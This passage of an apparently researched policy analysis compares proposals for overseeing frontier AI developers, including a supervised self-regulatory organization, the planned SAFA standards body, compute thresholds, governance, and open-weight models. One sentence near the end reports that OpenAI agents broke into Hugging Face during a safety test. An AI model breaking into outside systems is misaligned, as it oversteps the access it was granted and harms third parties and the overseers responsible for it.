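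| OpenAI's CAISI blueprint | The most capable models | No board, since CAISI is a government unit | Congress, with developers hiring their own annual auditors | CAISI, plus assessors it certifies | Only the developer | Federal agencies couldn't use unevaluated models |
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers whose models reach set scores on capability tests | Independent technical experts and open-source representatives, among others | Mostly industry | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The body, once passing becomes compulsory | The same tests could apply to all frontier models |
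| Treasury plan | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Thomas's supervised SRO | Anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | A majority of independent governors, plus elected industry governors | Computing providers, through a levy | The SRO's own staff | The SRO, with its supervisor handling major violations | Foreign developers comply without a vote, and companies may deploy only cleared open-weight models |
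| Amodei's federal regime | Models above a computing threshold | No board proposed | Not set out | A government agency or authorized private testers | The government | Safety talks with China, alongside export controls |

### The 10²⁶-operation threshold

Thomas works out the machinery of a supervised SRO in more detail than anyone else. Under the July design, membership would extend to any organization that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total:

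training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model that uses a trillion parameters to process each of 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough to qualify. According to Thomas, only a handful of models on the market qualified in July.

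The threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing power it used. But it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the larger model's ability with far fewer operations. Google calls a simple count of operations both too broad and too narrow, but accepts 10²⁶ as a placeholder until someone develops a test of what models can do. Anthropic's June white paper instead combined several measures of a company's finances.

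Who updates the threshold may matter more than its initial value. Hassabis would leave updates to the standards body, and Google would leave them to either FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Thomas would give the job to the government supervisor, because the threshold determines who bears the costs of compliance and who votes on the rules. Members could otherwise set it just low enough to burden a rival or just high enough to keep a newcomer from voting. The supervisor could also designate a company as covered if it had clearly arranged its work to stay below the threshold.

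### Two-sided approval of independent governors

In April, Thomas proposed turning the Frontier Model Forum into the SRO and giving each member company a board seat. The July version drops the permanent company seats, though companies might keep them during a transition period. Members would elect the industry governors, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that suited only itself. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three.

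A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor. The candidate would then need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the appointment, but its approval wouldn't be required. Since there would be no sitting governors at the start, the law would name the first independent governors or set up a committee to choose them. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

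This should produce governors whom companies respect, which is Thomas's aim. It also lets industry take control by refusing to agree. On a board with nine independent governors and seven from industry, four industry governors could block every candidate. If three independent terms expired and nobody filled the seats, industry would have seven votes to six. The law could prevent this by keeping governors in office until their successors take over, or by letting the supervisor fill a long vacancy temporarily.

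Thomas would also let only the board remove its members, to protect them from a president who controls the supervisor. This would make the AI body easier to challenge in court, because the Fifth Circuit distinguished FINRA from the horse-racing authority partly on the ground that the SEC can remove FINRA's board members for cause.

### Rules, tests and licensed safety officers

Thomas expects that an SRO left alone would write one set of rules that satisfied its statute and then stop. To prevent this, the supervisor could request a rule on a particular topic:

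1. The supervisor asks for public comment on its request, then sends the topic to the SRO with a deadline set by law.
2. The SRO's technical staff draft a rule, with help from engineers on loan from member companies.
3. The SRO's board approves the draft and sends it to the supervisor, which must approve every rule before it takes effect.
4. If the SRO misses the deadline or responds inadequately, the supervisor issues its own rule.

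The supervisor could edit rules only on subjects listed in the law and would have to give reasons that a court could review. Companies would usually prefer to write the rule themselves, so the supervisor might seldom need to carry out its threat. Thomas would split CAISI and turn its model testers and interagency staff into a separate supervisor within the Commerce Department, so that the supervisor would have enough experts to make the threat credible.

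The SRO's enforcement staff would be separate from the people designing the tests and would audit everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Even models used only by the developer's own employees would have to pass a set of safety tests. OpenAI's proposal would require evaluation before public release and use periodic outside assessments to cover internal use. Thomas's version is better suited to a model that mainly helps its developer do research, since that model may do much of its work before public release.

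In an example Thomas gave in April, a developer's new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk, so the rules require further tests. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend it and impose fines, and the agency can sue if the SRO does nothing. The July version leaves suspensions after release and large fines mainly to the supervisor. The SRO would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and try to settle disputes before holding formal hearings.

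Each developer would also designate safety officers. Together they would form a standing committee with direct access to the SRO's board. Thomas takes this idea from a technical committee at NERC, the electricity SRO. Officers who sign off on required tests might need a license from the SRO.

A license would give an employee a personal reason to refuse to sign a misleading report, since signing could lead to losing the license and end their career. An officer who resigned could also take the license to another company. The idea is promising, but it would help less in AI than in accounting or law because so few companies train frontier models. An officer known for refusing to sign reports might have trouble finding another job. The license would therefore need to come with protection against dismissal, which is hard to define, as the dispute over OpenAI's three fired researchers shows.

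### Foreign and open-weight models

A US body could test every American model and still miss those that users download from abroad. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter a copy, and nobody can recall the models after release.

Thomas would not let foreign developers join the SRO. Its examiners would need security clearances for some tests, and Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Foreign developers would have to follow rules they had no part in writing, as foreign companies do when they list shares in New York. Cloud providers and resellers could not offer a closed foreign model until the SRO had certified the version used in the United States.

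Open-weight models need a different method because their developers may have no reason to cooperate. The supervisor would keep a registry of cleared models and test them at public expense. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for another test. A hospital that wanted to run a Chinese model on its own servers would check the registry, then attest under penalty that it hadn't altered the model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous abilities.

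The registry would spare the hospital from testing a model it didn't build. The attestation is less reliable, since harmless retraining on medical notes can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and the hospital might never notice. Thomas concedes that no scheme would stop a determined individual, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. This argument is more convincing for mistakes and data theft than for terrorism, where a few individuals are the main concern.

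OpenAI would keep unevaluated frontier models off government systems, which is easier to enforce but leaves private companies free to use them. Hassabis would let the same tests cover every frontier model, open or closed, and would exempt models below the frontier. Google eventually wants other countries to accept models that FARO has verified, in return for similar treatment. Such agreements would save companies from repeating tests, but each country would have to trust the other's testers.

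### How a supervised plan became an unsupervised one

Between July and September 2026, the plan for a frontier AI standards body lost its federal supervisor. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, separate from the order Trump signed in June, but the draft stalled. Reports give two explanations, which may both be true. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration.

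The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further, according to 李. On September 15 OpenAI announced that it was working with the other two on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On September 24 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

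As planned in September, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- work out how developers should carry out promises they had already made voluntarily
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted SAFA to supplement its work, but they had not settled how the two would divide it. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, though SAFA's standards could later cover their models if those models became capable enough. The group had not decided on membership rules, and Stan noted that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

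The people under discussion for its leadership came from both political parties. They included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included METR founder Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The group had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer have been under consideration.

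These advisers would bring rare expertise, but their other roles could conflict with SAFA's work. METR might apply for certification as an auditor, and the OpenAI Foundation controls a company that SAFA would oversee. SAFA could still use their advice if they stayed out of decisions about certification and about OpenAI.

SAFA's founders did not appear to have announced a launch by early December 2026, and the detailed accounts of the body still dated from September. It therefore remained a plan, and the founders may have changed its tasks since September.

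Meanwhile, the White House pursued a different voluntary arrangement. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". By including Meta, the accord reached further than SAFA's planned first round. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

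### Would a new body entrench the largest companies?

Companies that write safety rules can make them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). 李 reports that some people in the industry had the same worry about SAFA, especially for open-source developers who might have no say in its standards.

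Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance wouldn't keep anyone out. Newcomers and their investors could also comment on the rules, and the government could then reject any that harmed competition.

The argument about cost holds for the largest developers but is weaker near the proposed threshold. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, not counting staff and failed experiments. If compliance cost $40 million a year, that would be 1% of a $4 billion budget but 29% of the computing bill for a newcomer training at that scale. Charging members in proportion to revenue would help, as would having the body pay for smaller developers' tests.

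Startups also face barriers other than money. A three-month wait for test results could make a startup miss its only product launch of the year, and a startup may not want engineers from larger rivals to examine its model. Thomas wants new developers to belong to the SRO so that they can vote on such rules, but SAFA's founders could settle the first thresholds and auditing requirements before most of the affected companies had joined. Thomas relies most on a supervising agency for protection, but SAFA would have no agency to reject a rule that favored its founders. Without a law, the founders would also have less antitrust protection.

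### Would the public have a say?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead in that competition and preparing to go public. Even if Amodei's concern was sincere, the people who set the pace would have a lot of money at stake.

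OpenAI similarly wrote in its June blueprint that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. Three months later it was helping to plan SAFA, a body without government oversight. This is less contradictory than it seems if SAFA is a stopgap, since the White House had asked the companies to go first. It would become a contradiction if SAFA's founders later used its existence as an argument against legislation.

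Thomas argues that a supervised SRO would give the public more influence than it has now, because companies already shape AI policy through private lobbying, while an SRO would have to publish its proposed rules, accept comments and seat independent governors. This is a good reply, but it depends on the supervisor and the statute. Nobody could make SAFA publish a draft or answer a comment unless its own charter required it to.

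The public also needs to see results. Under Google's plan, auditors would report confidentially to FARO after the company had a chance to address their findings. This would protect trade secrets and keep attackers from learning about weaknesses. But, as with INPO's unpublished grades, the public couldn't check the results or tell whether a company had a clean audit or had hurriedly fixed a serious fault. OpenAI would require developers to publish CAISI's findings and their response, which is better for the public. A body could keep technical details secret but publish which tests a model failed and whether the developer had corrected the problem.

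### What could a body do without a statute?

SAFA could expel a company that broke its rules, but the company could keep selling its models. SAFA's founders could each agree by contract to pay fines, but a developer that never joined would owe nothing. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan.

Experience in AI supports this. Thomas describes how Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for new models in early 2026, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A joint promise would be stronger because each company could watch the others, but it could still fail if one member or outsider decided to move faster.

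Thomas suggests a way to give SAFA some enforcement power before Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial cooperation for national security, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. SAFA would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI, and federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that followed the approved guidelines. CAISI would then have some oversight of SAFA, and companies with large government contracts would have a reason to comply. A company could still ignore the guidelines if it gave up federal business, and a future president could end the arrangement.

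An incident in 2026 suggests that a purchasing rule wouldn't be enough, because harm can happen before a developer has a product for buyers to refuse. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents reportedly broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code (李 recounts the report).

### Is a separate body needed at all?

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new system of private assessors. CAISI already tests models, and METR has staff inside Anthropic. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organization.

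Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give a government agency everything an SRO offers, including high salaries, industry funding and quick rulemaking. It has never done so, but it has repeatedly given those features to SROs. Britain's AI Security Institute is some evidence that high salaries matter less than Thomas assumes.

Duplication is a more serious problem for Thomas's design. In April Thomas criticized schemes that license private auditors, arguing that the government would have to run its own tests to check the auditors' results. The July design has much the same weakness. Its supervisor would need many of the same scarce and expensive experts as the SRO, because it would evaluate models before release, test open-weight models, hear appeals and write any rule that the SRO failed to write.

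A private body would still be useful if the government couldn't hire enough of those experts, or if a president wanted the tests to stop. An SRO with its own income and staff would at least keep examining models and could warn the public about what it found. But if CAISI could grow large enough, giving it more money and the power to delay a release would be simpler than having two organizations, and companies would have fewer votes on their own rules.

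### What the new Congress may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but Democratic leaders had joined calls for a bill. Amodei published the November outline as that change approached and warned that the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. He also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in the essay, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coolly outside the company.

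The president remains the main obstacle. On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), though earlier that month he had said some guardrails were acceptable. Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto, so a bill would probably need either Trump's consent or many Republican votes. Nvidia's opposition also still matters. Huang privately briefed two House committees in early December and was due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3.

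The election also changed the bargain that Thomas described in April, when neither side could get its way alone. Companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and safety advocates wanted enforceable national rules, so a supervised SRO might have given each what it needed. Democrats can now write a bill without offering as much in return. Parekh described the prospect as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", meaning national minimum rules that states could exceed. OpenAI instead wants one federal framework to replace state laws on frontier safety risks. An offer to override state laws could still win concessions, because a company facing different rules in several states might accept a stricter federal body to avoid them.

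A smaller bill has a better chance of passing than any of the full designs. Google, OpenAI and Amodei support outside audits or tests and the reporting of serious incidents. Congress could require both and give CAISI permanent funding, while postponing a decision on the power to block a release. The government would then learn more about frontier models, but the bill would not settle who may act on that information.

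If SAFA launches first, Congress could also recognize it as the official SRO, as Thomas once proposed for the Frontier Model Forum. This would save time, but the founders would already have chosen its leaders, thresholds and approved auditors. A law could require SAFA to hold new board elections and submit all its existing rules to the supervisor before any became binding.
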